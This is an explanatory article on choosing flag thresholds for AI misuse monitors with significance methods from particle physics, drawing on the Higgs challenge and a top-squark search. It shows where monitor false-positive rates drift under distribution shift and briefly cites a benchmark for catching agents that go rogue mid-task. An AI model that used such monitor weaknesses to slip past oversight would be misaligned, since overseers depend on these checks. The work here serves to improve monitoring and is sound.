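# Choosing flag thresholds for AI misuse monitors by statistical significance, and what uncertain rates cost

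## Monitor scores, thresholds and the significance of an excess

AI misuse monitoring automatically screens traffic to an AI model for signs that someone is using the model to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or designing a weapon. The monitor is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to give each new item of traffic a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like misuse. Someone picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every item that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more traffic from innocent users.

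Particle physicists face a version of the same choice. They train a classifier to tell rare collisions from a great many ordinary ones, and often set its threshold, or "cut", where the expected excess of rare events would be most statistically significant. This step takes little effort because it doesn't change the trained classifier. No developer appears to have published a test of it on a misuse monitor, though it might seem suitable because misuse is also rare. The case for or against it therefore has to rest on the mathematics, the physicists' own results and what AI developers have disclosed about their thresholds. Much of that case depends on how well anyone knows the rates used in the calculation.

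### From a score to a flag

The Iris Cyber Probe is a current monitor that Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the company Reflection AI on top of a large language model called Beam. They describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The probe is a small neural network that, at every token, takes in Beam's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce the next token) and outputs a score for how harmful the conversation looks at that point. It learned from over a million stretches of conversation, each labeled harmful or harmless.

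Training adjusts the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters so as to reduce a training loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an item with score p and label y (1 for misuse, 0 for harmless) it is

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the item is misuse and 2.30 if it is harmless. The loss does not depend on the flag threshold, so if two operators used the same trained probe with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.97, further training on this loss would not show which of them had chosen well. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of learning probabilities from the decision problem of acting on them. The library's default cutoff is 0.5, but the best cutoff in the guide's insurance example is around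 0.02. The guide also warns against tuning the threshold on the data used to train the classifier.

A score of 0.99 may mean a much lower chance of misuse than 99%. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless examples equal weight in the loss, so even a perfect fit would produce scores that are correct probabilities only if half of all traffic were misuse. At that rate, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99, meaning the score is 99 times more probable for misuse than for harmless traffic. If only one item in 10,000 is misuse, the same evidence raises the chance of misuse to about 1%.

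### How many flags are true

The share of all traffic that is misuse is the misuse rate, π, also known as the base rate. It has nothing to do with the monitor. The catch rate is the share of misuse that the monitor flags (machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate, physicists signal efficiency), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are misuse, depends on all of these:

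precision = π × catch rate / [π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

Suppose a monitor checks a million items and one in 10,000 is misuse, for a total of 100. If the monitor catches 50% of misuse and has a false-positive rate of 0.6%, it flags 50 of those 100 items and about 6,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are misuse, is 50/6,050, or about 0.8%. These numbers are invented, but the false-positive rate is realistic. At one setting, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of the harmless sessions in a collection of ordinary coding work.

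Precision can look far better on a test set because test sets hold more misuse than real traffic does. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue partway through a task, reports a monitor with a 95.4% catch rate and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Rogue behaviour made up 8.1% of the test set, and precision was about 60%. At a misuse rate of one in 10,000, the same monitor's precision would be 0.17%.

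*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, expresses the obstacle in terms of the ratio of catch rate to false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, that ratio must reach 99 for half the flags to be true. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it must reach 9,999, and the imaginary monitor's ratio is only 83. To reach 9,999 with the same catch rate, the monitor would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.6% to 0.005%.

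All these rates depend on what counts as an item. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-positive rate of 5% per check becomes 40% per task if a harmless task goes through ten independent checks. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole conversations because a single false flag can interrupt honest work.

### The physicist's question

Most human reviewers would find a precision of 0.8% hopelessly low. A physicist might accept it, because the physicist wants to know whether the total number of flagged events exceeds what the background alone would produce.

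*On the impact of selected modern deep-learning techniques* (Strong, 2020) explains why the question takes that form at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Detectors record only the end products of a collision, and different processes can leave the same products, so the recorded collisions are unlabelled. Physicists simulate both kinds of event, estimate how many of each should pass the threshold, and compare the total they observe with the number expected from known processes alone.

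Write s for the expected number of true items above the threshold (the signal) and b for the expected number of false ones (the background). Even if b is exactly right, the actual count of background events scatters around it by chance, with a standard deviation of √b. An excess of s events therefore stands about

s/√b

standard deviations above the background, and this is the simplest measure of significance. The formal definition, in Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, goes through the p-value, the probability that background alone would produce data at least as extreme as those observed. The significance Z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has exactly that probability left in its upper tail. Particle physicists conventionally want a Z of at least 5, which corresponds to a p-value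 of about 3 in 10 million, before they speak of a discovery.

The shortcut s/√b overstates the significance when the signal is not small beside the background. Cowan and colleagues start instead from a likelihood-ratio test, which for an observed count n above b gives Z = √(2[n ln(n/b) + b − n]). They then replace n with the count to expect if the signal is real, s + b. The result is the approximate median significance, or AMS:

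AMS = √(2[(s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s]).

With s = 50 and b = 100, s/√b is 5.0 and the AMS is 4.65, so an experiment can reach the discovery threshold by s/√b but miss it by the AMS, which is the better formula. The two converge as s/b shrinks.

The two formulas agree closely for the imaginary monitor. Its 50 true and 6,000 false flags per million items have a significance of about 0.6 by either formula, which is too low to be evidence of misuse. Over 100 million items, s and b both grow a hundredfold, so s/√b grows tenfold and the significance passes 6, but precision is still 0.8%. The operator could be almost certain that the 605,000 flags included misuse and still be no better able to tell which 5,000 were true. That certainty also depends on the expected background being right.

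### Three rules for the threshold

An operator who can put a price on mistakes can choose the threshold with the least expected cost. Let a false alarm cost C_FA and a miss C_miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has probability p of being misuse, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average and letting it through costs p × C_miss, so flagging is cheaper once the odds p/(1 − p) exceed C_FA/C_miss. Those odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone saw the item, π/(1 − π). The rule is therefore to flag when

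likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π)/π.

The same condition appears, for two general hypotheses and two actions, in *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one item in 10,000 is misuse, the operator should flag anything with a likelihood ratio above 10. If the misuse rate is really one in 100,000, the threshold should be 100. The threshold is therefore only as accurate as the losses and prior probabilities used to set it, which usually rest on educated guesses, according to *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016). Google DeepMind uses a related rule, choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

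Plenty of operators could not price a miss but do know how many false alarms their service can stand. The Neyman–Pearson rule, which takes its name from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, turns that tolerance into a limit α and asks for the threshold t that will

maximise catch rate(t), subject to false-positive rate(t) ≤ α.

Choosing a threshold by limiting the false-positive rate uses neither the misuse rate nor any cost. Alfano and colleagues took a similar approach, choosing thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set held back from training. Nobody observes the true false-positive rate, so, as *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) points out, a threshold can at best respect the limit with high probability. Gao shows that if the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless examples,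 and only higher scores are flagged, the chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is at most (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence in a 5% limit, m has to be at least 59; for a limit of 0.6% it is about 500. One of Gao's four test settings had 23 such examples, too few to certify any threshold at that confidence even for a 10% limit.

The physicists' rule is to choose the t that will

maximise AMS(s(t), b(t)), with s = N × π × catch rate and b = N × (1 − π) × false-positive rate,

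where N is the number of items. Strong describes the balance it has to strike: a region that is too wide lets background wash out the signal, and one that is too narrow leaves too few events. For rare misuse the rule simplifies. When s is much smaller than b, the AMS is close to s/√b, in which N and π only set the scale, and the best threshold is the one where catch rate/√(false-positive rate) peaks. Lowering the threshold a little pays as long as the newly admitted items have a likelihood ratio more than half the average among those already flagged. For the imaginary monitor that average is 83, so the break-even point is about 42.

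An operator who counts a miss as 1,000 false alarms would keep lowering the threshold for anything above 10. The two rules differ here because the significance rule doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It also sets no limit on false alarms. Its optimum is the best threshold for finding out whether the traffic contains any misuse, but it may not be a good threshold for an operator who has to act on individual flags.

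### Which numbers are uncertain

The √b in the formula covers only statistical uncertainty, the chance scatter in a count, which shrinks relative to the count as more data arrive. A systematic uncertainty is in a quantity that the calculation treats as known, and repeating the measurement repeats the error. In an example from Barlow's *Systematic Errors*, a physicist finds how often a particle decays in a certain way by dividing the number of such decays by the total number of decays and by the detector's efficiency. More data reduce the relative error in the count but not the error in the efficiency, unless someone takes other steps to determine the efficiency more precisely. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) puts the expected background in the same class as the efficiency.

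The symbol ρ is the relative error in the expected background that does not shrink with more data. If ρ is 1%, a background of 6,000 is uncertain by 60 items, which is more than the 50 true flags, and the proportion is the same at 100 million items. A slightly wrong false-positive rate could then produce the entire excess of six standard deviations. A longer version of the AMS includes ρ, and the search for supersymmetric quarks discussed below depends on it. Physicists don't consider the problem solved. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, ran a competition on simulated Higgs boson data in which entrants had to cope with hidden shifts, including shifts in the total size of the background.

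For a misuse monitor, both the misuse rate, which sets s, and the false-positive rate, which sets b, may be uncertain in this way. An error in the misuse rate makes the expected excess too large or too small, while an error in the false-positive rate can produce an apparent excess even when there is no misuse.

The false-positive rate can differ from one dataset to another, even though harmless traffic is plentiful. The threshold that Alfano and colleagues set for 5% flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in their main test set, but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, about a tenth of the intended rate. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use software tools, Gao found that thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0%. For the monitor at 18.7%, Gao puts the probability of so large a gap at 0.2% if the calibration and test data had been alike.

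The AI developer Anthropic met the same difficulty on live traffic. It worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Zero false positives among, say, 300 harmless prompts would still be compatible with a true rate near 1%, but a larger test would reduce that statistical uncertainty. When events in the Middle East later brought nuclear weapons into the news, the deployed classifier began flagging conversations that were only about those events. More test prompts of the original kind would not have revealed the false-positive rate for that week's traffic.

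## How the 2014 Higgs challenge tuned thresholds for significance after training

The 2014 Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge shows how a threshold chosen by significance performs in the easier case, when the rates are known. Physicists ran it as a large public competition. Entrants had to pick out Higgs bosons among simulated collisions, and the organisers ranked them by approximate median significance (AMS). Because every event came from a simulator, the organisers knew which events were signal and how many of each kind to expect.

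### The task and the score

The data simulated a year of collisions in ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 through its decays into pairs of other bosons, and they now wanted firm evidence of its decay into two tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. As Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues (2014) explain in *Learning to discover*, such evidence is hard to get because the Z boson also decays into two taus, far more often, and its mass is so close to that of the Higgs that the two kinds of event look alike. Entrants received 250,000 labelled events, each described by 30 features, and had to sort another 550,000 into signal and background.

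A simulator can produce any number of Higgs events, so the mix of signal and background in the training set was very different from the mix in nature. *Introduction to the HEPML workshop and the HiggsML challenge* (Kégl, Rousseau and colleagues, 2014) puts the real numbers for 2012 at about 1,000 signal events and 500,000 background events after a first selection. Each simulated event therefore came with a weight. The weights in any region add up to the number of real events expected there, so s and b are the total weights of the signal and background events above the threshold.

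Anyone testing a misuse monitor on an artificially balanced set would need the same correction. If 1,000 examples of misuse and 1,000 harmless ones represent a million items, of which 100 are misuse, each misuse example has a weight of 0.1 and each harmless one a weight of about 1,000. Each extra false flag in the test therefore adds about 1,000 to b.

The organisers withheld the weights of the test events because an event's weight is nearly enough to determine its label. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that some later researchers trained on the weights anyway and got spectacular but meaningless results.

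The score was the AMS with a constant of 10 added to the background:

AMS = √(2[(s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s]).

In trial runs without the constant, the AMS sometimes peaked in a tiny region with hardly any background, where its value varied too much for a fair ranking. The constant lowers the AMS in such regions. With s = 5 and b = 1, the AMS drops from 3.4 to 1.4, but with s = 250 and b = 5,000 it barely changes, from 3.51 to 3.50.

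ATLAS announced that 1,785 teams had taken part, a record for the competition website Kaggle. Gábor Melis won with an AMS of 3.806, ahead of Tim Salimans with 3.789 and Pierre Courtiol with 3.787. No team came near the 5 that physicists want for a discovery. *How Machine Learning won the Higgs Boson Challenge* (Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues, 2016) reports that a benchmark built on software physicists already used scored about 3.50 and came 782nd. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the benchmark would have needed about 18% more collisions to match Melis's score.

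Strong examined a later claim of an AMS of 3.979 and concluded that it probably came from counting the test data twice. Doubling the data multiplies the AMS by about √2, so the method's real score would be near 2.8. An AMS means little unless the amount of data behind it is fixed, and the same would be true of a misuse monitor's significance over a day or a month of traffic.

### Training first, threshold second

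The AMS is hard to train a classifier on. It jumps whenever an event crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient, and it is not a sum of contributions from each event, as ordinary training losses are. Most entrants, including Melis, instead trained a classifier on a standard loss, usually the logistic loss, then tried different thresholds on held-out events and kept the one with the highest AMS. Physicists already worked in much the same way before the challenge.

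Melis's entry averaged 70 neural networks, each trained to minimise cross-entropy. Melis also tried to optimise the AMS directly with genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection. He reports in his slides, *HEP, HEP, Hooray* (2015), that this "overfitted terribly": the formulas did well on the events used to select them and badly on new ones. The organisers concluded from the whole contest that the two-stage method beats direct optimisation of the AMS.

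That conclusion comes from comparing teams that differed in skill, computing power and much else. The scores also don't show how much the second stage contributed, because nearly all the top teams seem to have tuned a threshold. Melis's classifier was better than its rivals at almost any threshold, which suggests that he won by ranking the events better rather than by choosing a better threshold.

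### Why ordinary training is enough

Kotłowski (2014), in *Consistent optimization of AMS by logistic loss minimization*, proved that a classifier with nearly perfect probabilities also has a nearly perfect AMS once its threshold is tuned. The two stages therefore fit together, even though cross-entropy depends on the probabilities given to all the events and the AMS depends only on which events end up above the threshold.

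The theorem relates two shortfalls, called regrets. For this purpose s and b are shares of all items instead of counts. The AMS regret is the squared AMS of the best conceivable classifier, whose shares are s\* and b\*, minus the squared AMS of the classifier in hand. The logistic regret, R, is the classifier's average logistic loss minus the lowest average that any classifier could achieve. (Logistic loss is cross-entropy written in terms of a raw score instead of a probability.) Even the lowest average is above zero, because some signal and background events look identical. If the threshold is the one that maximises the AMS for the trained classifier, then

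AMS regret ≤ (s\*/b\*) × √(R/2).

The proof begins by replacing the AMS with a simple bill for mistakes. The squared AMS is a convex function of s and b, which means that its surface never dips below a flat plane touching it at one point. Kotłowski uses the plane that touches at the best classifier's s\* and b\*. The slope of this plane puts a price A on each unit of signal lost and a price B on each unit of background let in, so for any other classifier

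AMS regret ≤ A(s\* − s) + B(b − b\*),

with A = 2 ln(1 + s\*/b\*) and B = 2[s\*/b\* − ln(1 + s\*/b\*)].

Only the ratio of the two weights, A for a miss and B for a false alarm, affects which classifier has the lowest weighted error. Dividing both by A + B gives a false alarm weight c = B/(A + B) and a miss weight 1 − c. The AMS regret is then at most A + B times the amount by which the classifier's weighted error exceeds the lowest possible.

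A + B equals 2s\*/b\*. Kotłowski gives s\*/b\*, apparently having dropped the 2 in the AMS formula when taking derivatives, so the argument supports a bound twice the printed one. The error does not affect c, and the AMS regret still goes to zero as R does.

The rest of the proof links the excess cost to the logistic loss, one item at a time. Suppose an item has a true probability η of being signal and the classifier estimates it as q. The expected cost is c(1 − η) if the item is flagged and (1 − c)η if it is let through. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when η is above c, and the wrong decision adds |η − c|. A classifier that flags whenever q is above c makes the wrong decision only if c lies between q and η, so the extra cost is never more than |η − q|, the error in the estimated probability.

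Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates that error to the training loss. It implies that the item's logistic regret is at least 2(η − q)², so the extra cost is at most the square root of half that regret. The same bound holds on average over all items, because an average of square roots is never greater than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). This proves the bound for a threshold at c. Tuning the threshold for the AMS does at least as well, so the bound also holds for the tuned threshold.

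The bound from Pinsker's inequality can be loose. With η = 3%, q = 1% and c = 2.4%, the classifier wrongly lets the item through, which adds 0.006 to the expected loss. The bound is 0.081, more than 13 times as much.

When misuse is rare, the bound is too loose to be useful as a numerical guarantee. The squared AMS is then about s\*²/b\*, so even the printed bound only guarantees that the fraction lost is at most √(R/2)/s\*. The imaginary monitor from the previous section flags 50 true items per million. If that were the best possible result, guaranteeing that no more than 10% of the squared AMS is lost would require a logistic regret below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A useless monitor that gave every item a probability of one in 10,000 would have a total logistic loss of only about 0.001, and no real monitor is likely to come within 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the lowest possible logistic loss. The theorem shows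 that the two-stage method itself does not prevent reaching the best AMS, but evidence that it works well with an imperfect classifier has to come from results such as those of the challenge.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, extend the argument from significance to a family of other measures, including the F-measure, which combines precision and catch rate. They point out that nobody needs to know during training how harmful each kind of mistake is, because that affects only the threshold. A developer could therefore train one monitor on cross-entropy and set its threshold by significance or by the harm of a miss, without retraining. Because the theorem also covers these other measures, it gives no reason to prefer significance.

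### The cost ratio hidden in the threshold

The proof also gives the probability at which the ideal classifier starts to flag:

c = 1 − (b\*/s\*) ln(1 + s\*/b\*).

When signal is scarce, c is approximately s\*/(2b\*), which is half the ratio of true flags to false ones. Kégl and colleagues give an example with 250 signal and 5,000 background events above the threshold, which gives an AMS of 3.5. If that threshold is the best one, c is 2.4%, and a physicist should keep any event with more than a 2.4% chance of being a Higgs boson.

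An operator minimising expected cost would choose the same threshold if a miss were (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm, or about 40 times as bad in this example. Maximising significance is therefore a form of cost-sensitive classification in which the data determine the cost ratio. The table gives the ratio for several cases, assuming each threshold maximises significance.

| Case | True flags per false flag | Flag above a probability of | A miss counts as |
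|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs example | 0.05 | 2.4% | 40 false alarms |
| Imaginary monitor, misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.0083 | 0.41% | 240 false alarms |
| Same monitor, misuse rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.00083 | 0.042% | 2,400 false alarms |
| A monitor with half its flags true | 1 | 31% | 2.3 false alarms |

A tenfold drop in the misuse rate makes each miss count ten times as much, although the misuse is no more harmful. A better monitor, with more true flags per false one, makes each miss count for less. Two monitors with the same proportion of true flags would have the same cost ratio even if one looked for spam and the other for attempts to build a biological weapon.

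Physicists can accept this because losing one Higgs boson matters only through its effect on the total. For an operator who has to stop individual acts of misuse, a cost ratio of 240 would match the harm only by coincidence.

The rule does have the practical advantage that an operator whose estimate of the misuse rate is off by a factor of ten would still choose the right threshold for significance. The second and third rows of the table use the same score threshold, a likelihood ratio of about 42, because c and the misuse rate fall together. Under the cost rule, a tenfold drop in the misuse rate multiplies the required likelihood ratio by ten.

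### Feeding the significance back into training

Mackey, Bryan and Mo (2014), in *Weighted Classification Cascades for Optimizing Discovery Significance in the HiggsML Challenge*, use the AMS during training without differentiating it. They alternate between training a classifier, with one weight on misses and another on false alarms, and updating those weights. After each round they count the resulting s and b, calculate u = ln(1 + s/b), and train again with a weight of u on misses and eᵘ − u − 1 on false alarms. Each round that lowers the weighted error on the training data is guaranteed to raise the AMS on that data.

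These weights imply exactly Kotłowski's threshold. Flagging an item with probability p is worthwhile when p × u exceeds (1 − p)(eᵘ − u − 1), and with u = ln(1 + s/b) the two sides are equal at p = c. Kotłowski's procedure trains once and uses the cost ratio afterward to set the threshold, while the cascade uses the current ratio during training to make each new classifier concentrate on the mistakes that matter at that ratio. This could help a classifier too simple to get all the probabilities right, but one that already got them right would gain nothing.

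Raising the AMS on the training data can cause overfitting, so the team took s and b from held-out events when updating the weights. The held-out AMS often stopped rising at about the third round. In the competition, the team's ordinary models together scored 3.67, enough for 198th place. Adding cascades to the mixture raised the score to 3.726, which moved the team up to 31st.

Part of that gain may be unrelated to the AMS, because averaging in more models often helps. After the contest the team scored 3.72 with five ordinary models and five cascades, but did not report a score for ten ordinary models for comparison. Melis reached 3.806 without cascades. On this evidence, using the significance in training is at best a modest improvement over tuning the threshold afterwards.

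### Why the best threshold is hard to find

The threshold was hard to tune, even though it is a single number, because the AMS is noisy. Melis complained that the AMS is "too wiggly". When he split the training data into parts and tested on each in turn, it varied by up to 0.15 in either direction, nine times his winning margin over Salimans. Kégl and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of a final score at about 0.04, even with the classifier and threshold fixed.

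Few background events survive a strict threshold, so chance can noticeably change the measured significance. If the background consists of 25 test events, chance will often reduce them to 20, which raises s/√b by 12%. With 5,000 events, a fluctuation of the same statistical size raises it by only 0.7%. Heavily weighted events make the fluctuations larger, because each one changes b substantially. A search over hundreds of thresholds for the highest AMS will therefore tend to pick one where the background was low by chance, and that advantage won't carry over to new data.

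The public leaderboard showed live scores on 100,000 of the test events, while the other 450,000 decided the final ranking. Luboš Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score and led the public leaderboard, but finished eighth in the final ranking. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe a sharp peak in the team's AMS curve on the public events that was missing on the private ones. When the organisers resampled the test data, Melis stayed first, but second and third place could have swapped.

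More held-out data would help, but slowly. Kotłowski shows that the error from choosing a threshold on m held-out items shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many items. A monitor's operator usually has plenty of harmless traffic, but a strict threshold leaves few false positives from which to estimate the rate. Out of 100,000 harmless items, the imaginary monitor would flag about 600 at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but only five at 0.005%, the rate it would need for half its flags to be true.

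Melis got steadier estimates by pooling the predictions from all parts of the data before calculating a single AMS. Averaging the AMS values of the separate parts worked less well because each was calculated from so few events. He also averaged models trained on different subsets of the data, which raised his scores by about 0.1.

Strong, who reworked the challenge in 2020 with newer neural networks, changed how the threshold is picked. His method treats each held-out event's score as a possible threshold and calculates the AMS there. It then sets the threshold to the average score of the 10% of events with the highest AMS, so that a single chance peak has little influence. LUMIN, the software library that Strong wrote for the work, includes the method as a function. By default, the function averages over the top 5% and ignores scores below 0.9.

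One version of Strong's model had a peak AMS of 4.04 on the held-out events, 3.85 on the same events at the averaged threshold, and 3.81 on the public test events. The final version had a lower peak, 3.95, but scored slightly higher on the test, 3.82. The peak therefore overstated test performance by as much as 0.23 and was a poor guide to which model was better. The value at the averaged threshold was much closer to the test score. None of these figures is a test score at the peak threshold, so they don't show how much averaging helped. Averaging could even lower the score if the AMS curve had two separate peaks, because the average might fall in the dip between them.

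All of these remedies deal with chance scatter. The challenge left out systematic errors in the background, and Adam-Bourdarios and colleagues expected its simplifications to have only a minor influence on the search's sensitivity. A few months later, Kégl and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, gave an example in which systematic error matters more. In the region with 250 signal events, they put the background at 5,000 ± 500 events. The AMS of 3.5 ignores this uncertainty, but a true background 250 events higher than expected, half a standard deviation, would produce the entire excess with no Higgs bosons. With the same 10% error, a stricter threshold that kept 50 signal events and 100 ± 10 background events would leave an excess five times as large as the error.

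## A search for supersymmetric quarks with an uncertain background

A physicist can allow for an uncertain background in two ways. One is to include the uncertainty in the training loss, so that the classifier learns to favour regions where the background matters less. The other is to train on cross-entropy as usual and choose the threshold with a formula that includes the uncertainty. *Direct optimisation of the discovery significance when training neural networks* (Elwood and Krücker, 2018) compares the two in a simulated search for top squarks.

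Top squarks are hypothetical heavy partners of the top quark, predicted by supersymmetry. Each would decay into a top quark and a lighter supersymmetric particle that escapes the detector unseen. The background was the ordinary production of a top quark and its antiparticle, which is far more common and leaves similar traces. Elwood and Krücker tried two sets of masses, measured in GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV). In the first, the top squark has a mass of 900 GeV and the unseen particle has a mass of 100 GeV. This large gap releases a lot of energy, so the events stand out, but the collider would produce few of them. In the second, the masses are 600 GeV and 400 GeV. The collider would produce about 13 times as many of these events, but they are much harder to tell from background.

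### The AMS with an uncertain background

Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the error in the expected background, so that σ_b = ρb. The longer version of the AMS, which Elwood and Krücker take from Cowan and colleagues, is easiest to read with one quantity written separately:

b′ = b + sσ_b²/(b + σ_b²)

AMS = √(2[(s + b) ln((s + b)/b′) − (b²/σ_b²) ln(b′/b)]).

We can explain the formula by supposing that the physicist estimated b by counting background events in a separate control sample. A count of m events has a relative error of 1/√m, so a relative error of ρ corresponds to a control sample of 1/ρ² events. This number is the factor b²/σ_b² in the formula, and it is 100 for an error of 10% and four for an error of 50%. If there is no signal, the s extra events must also be background, and the estimate from the control sample must have been too low. Under that assumption, b′ is the background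 that best fits both counts. Raising the background from b to b′ makes the main count less surprising and the control count more surprising, and the AMS measures how badly b′ still fits the two counts together.

With a perfectly known background, b′ equals b and the formula reduces to the AMS of the previous sections. When the signal is small beside the background, it is close to

s/√(b + ρ²b²),

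where b is the statistical variance and ρ²b² the systematic variance.

The examples from Kégl and colleagues show how much the extra term matters. An excess of 250 events over a background of 5,000 has an AMS of 3.50 if the background is exact and 0.49 if it is uncertain by 10%. The stricter selection, with 50 signal events over a background of 100, drops only from 4.65 to 3.17.

### Three training losses and one threshold scan

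Elwood and Krücker trained one network on cross-entropy. They trained a second to minimise (s + b)/s², the inverse square of the simple significance formula s/√(s + b), which has no term for systematic uncertainty. They trained a third to minimise 1/AMS with the uncertainty included, and trained it afresh for different values of ρ.

The second and third losses use softened counts so that the significance has a usable gradient. An event with a score of 0.7 adds 0.7 to s if it is signal, or to b if it is background. Weights then scale the totals, as in the Higgs challenge.

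A network learns from one batch of examples at a time. Batches of 128 worked well for cross-entropy, but the significance computed on so small a batch depends heavily on how much high-scoring background it happens to contain. Elwood and Krücker needed batches of 4,096 to limit these fluctuations. The aware loss was also hard to train at first, because while s is small compared with σ_b, changes to the network barely affect the AMS and there is almost no gradient. Starting with about five passes through the data using the blind loss was enough to get past this stage.

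After training, they scanned thresholds for each of the three networks and kept the highest AMS. The cross-entropy network thus went through the same two stages that most entrants used in the 2014 Higgs challenge, except that the second stage now included the uncertainty. The table gives the significance for each value of ρ, with the expected signal and background in brackets.

| Model | Training loss | ρ = 10% | ρ = 30% | ρ = 50% |
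|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 GeV | Cross-entropy | 10.7 (74.4, 18.2) | 6.8 (44.0, 7.7) | 4.8 (40.5, 6.8) |
| 600 GeV | Blind to uncertainty | 7.0 (323, 326) | 2.56 (323, 326) | 1.55 (324, 327) |
| 600 GeV | Aware of uncertainty | 10.8 (78.4, 19.4) | 6.8 (25.9, 3.2) | 6.2 (11.9, 0.5) |
| 900 GeV | Cross-entropy | 4.5 (8.7, 1.7) | 4.0 (7.7, 1.2) | 3.5 (7.7, 1.2) |
| 900 GeV | Blind to uncertainty | 4.3 (7.7, 1.3) | 3.9 (7.7, 1.3) | 3.4 (7.7, 1.3) |
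| 900 GeV | Aware of uncertainty | 3.6 (6.6, 1.6) | 4.0 (3.5, 0.1) | 4.2 (3.3, 0.1) |

For the 600 GeV model, background uncertainty lowers the significance by much more than changing the loss can recover. Raising the uncertainty from 10% to 50% reduces the significance from 10.7 to 4.8 for the network trained with cross-entropy, and from 10.8 to 6.2 for the uncertainty-aware network.

With the numbers in brackets, we can separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the training. Suppose a physicist had tuned the cross-entropy network for an uncertainty of 10%, keeping 74.4 signal and 18.2 background events, but the uncertainty was really 50%. The formula gives that region an AMS of 4.1. Moving to the best threshold for 50% raises it to 4.8, and retraining with the aware loss raises it to 6.2. Retraining therefore adds about twice as much as moving the threshold, but this estimate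 is shaky. Because the number of simulated events is limited, the 6.2 has an error of ±0.6 and the 4.8 an error of ±0.3, so the gap between them is only about twice its combined error. The estimate also depends on a region with half an expected background event, where the highest point of a scan is especially likely to be high by chance.

### When awareness of uncertainty pays

At 900 GeV, by contrast, cross-entropy does better when the uncertainty is small. At 10% uncertainty it reaches 4.5 ± 0.3, compared with 3.6 ± 0.2 for the aware network. At 50% the aware network is ahead, at 4.2 ± 0.7 compared with 3.5 ± 0.3, but the difference is within the errors.

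The ratio of systematic to statistical variance, ρ²b²/b = ρ²b, explains most of this pattern. For the regions that the cross-entropy network selected in the 900 GeV model, ρ²b is about 0.02 at 10% uncertainty and 0.3 at 50%. So few events pass the threshold that statistical variance is larger than systematic variance even when the background estimate is poor. In the 600 GeV model the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and then to 1.7, and the aware loss performs clearly better only at 1.7. When ρ²b is well below 1, accounting for the uncertainty in the loss can improve the result only a little, and the aware loss is still noisier and harder to minimise than cross-entropy.

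The blind network did badly on the 600 GeV model even with a tuned threshold. No threshold gave it a ratio of signal to background much above 1, so the scan chose nearly the same threshold at every level of uncertainty. Its loss rewards the network for giving high scores to the right set of events, but gives it little reason to rank the events within that set. Elwood and Krücker found that any threshold above about 0.5 did well with both of the new losses, which they count as a convenience. This is no longer convenient if the estimate of ρ changes, because raising the blind network's threshold doesn't select a purer set of events. A network trained with cross-entropy still ranks those events, so it can be used for several values of ρ. An operator who doesn't yet know how uncertain a monitor's false-positive rate is would have good reason to prefer cross-entropy.

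Later work on significance losses hasn't always included the background uncertainty. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Loss function to optimise signal significance in particle physics*, built a loss from s/√b and tested it on a simple artificial problem. The loss reached about the same significance as cross-entropy while keeping more of the signal, which they present as an advantage. But for the same Z = s/√b, the signal-to-background ratio is s/b = Z²/s, so the region with more signal has a lower ratio and would lose more of its significance to an error in b.

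### The threshold rule and its ceiling

The simple form of the significance shows where the threshold should go. Lowering the threshold slightly adds ds true items and db false ones. The square of the significance is s²/(b + ρ²b²), and at its maximum the relative change in the numerator equals the relative change in the denominator:

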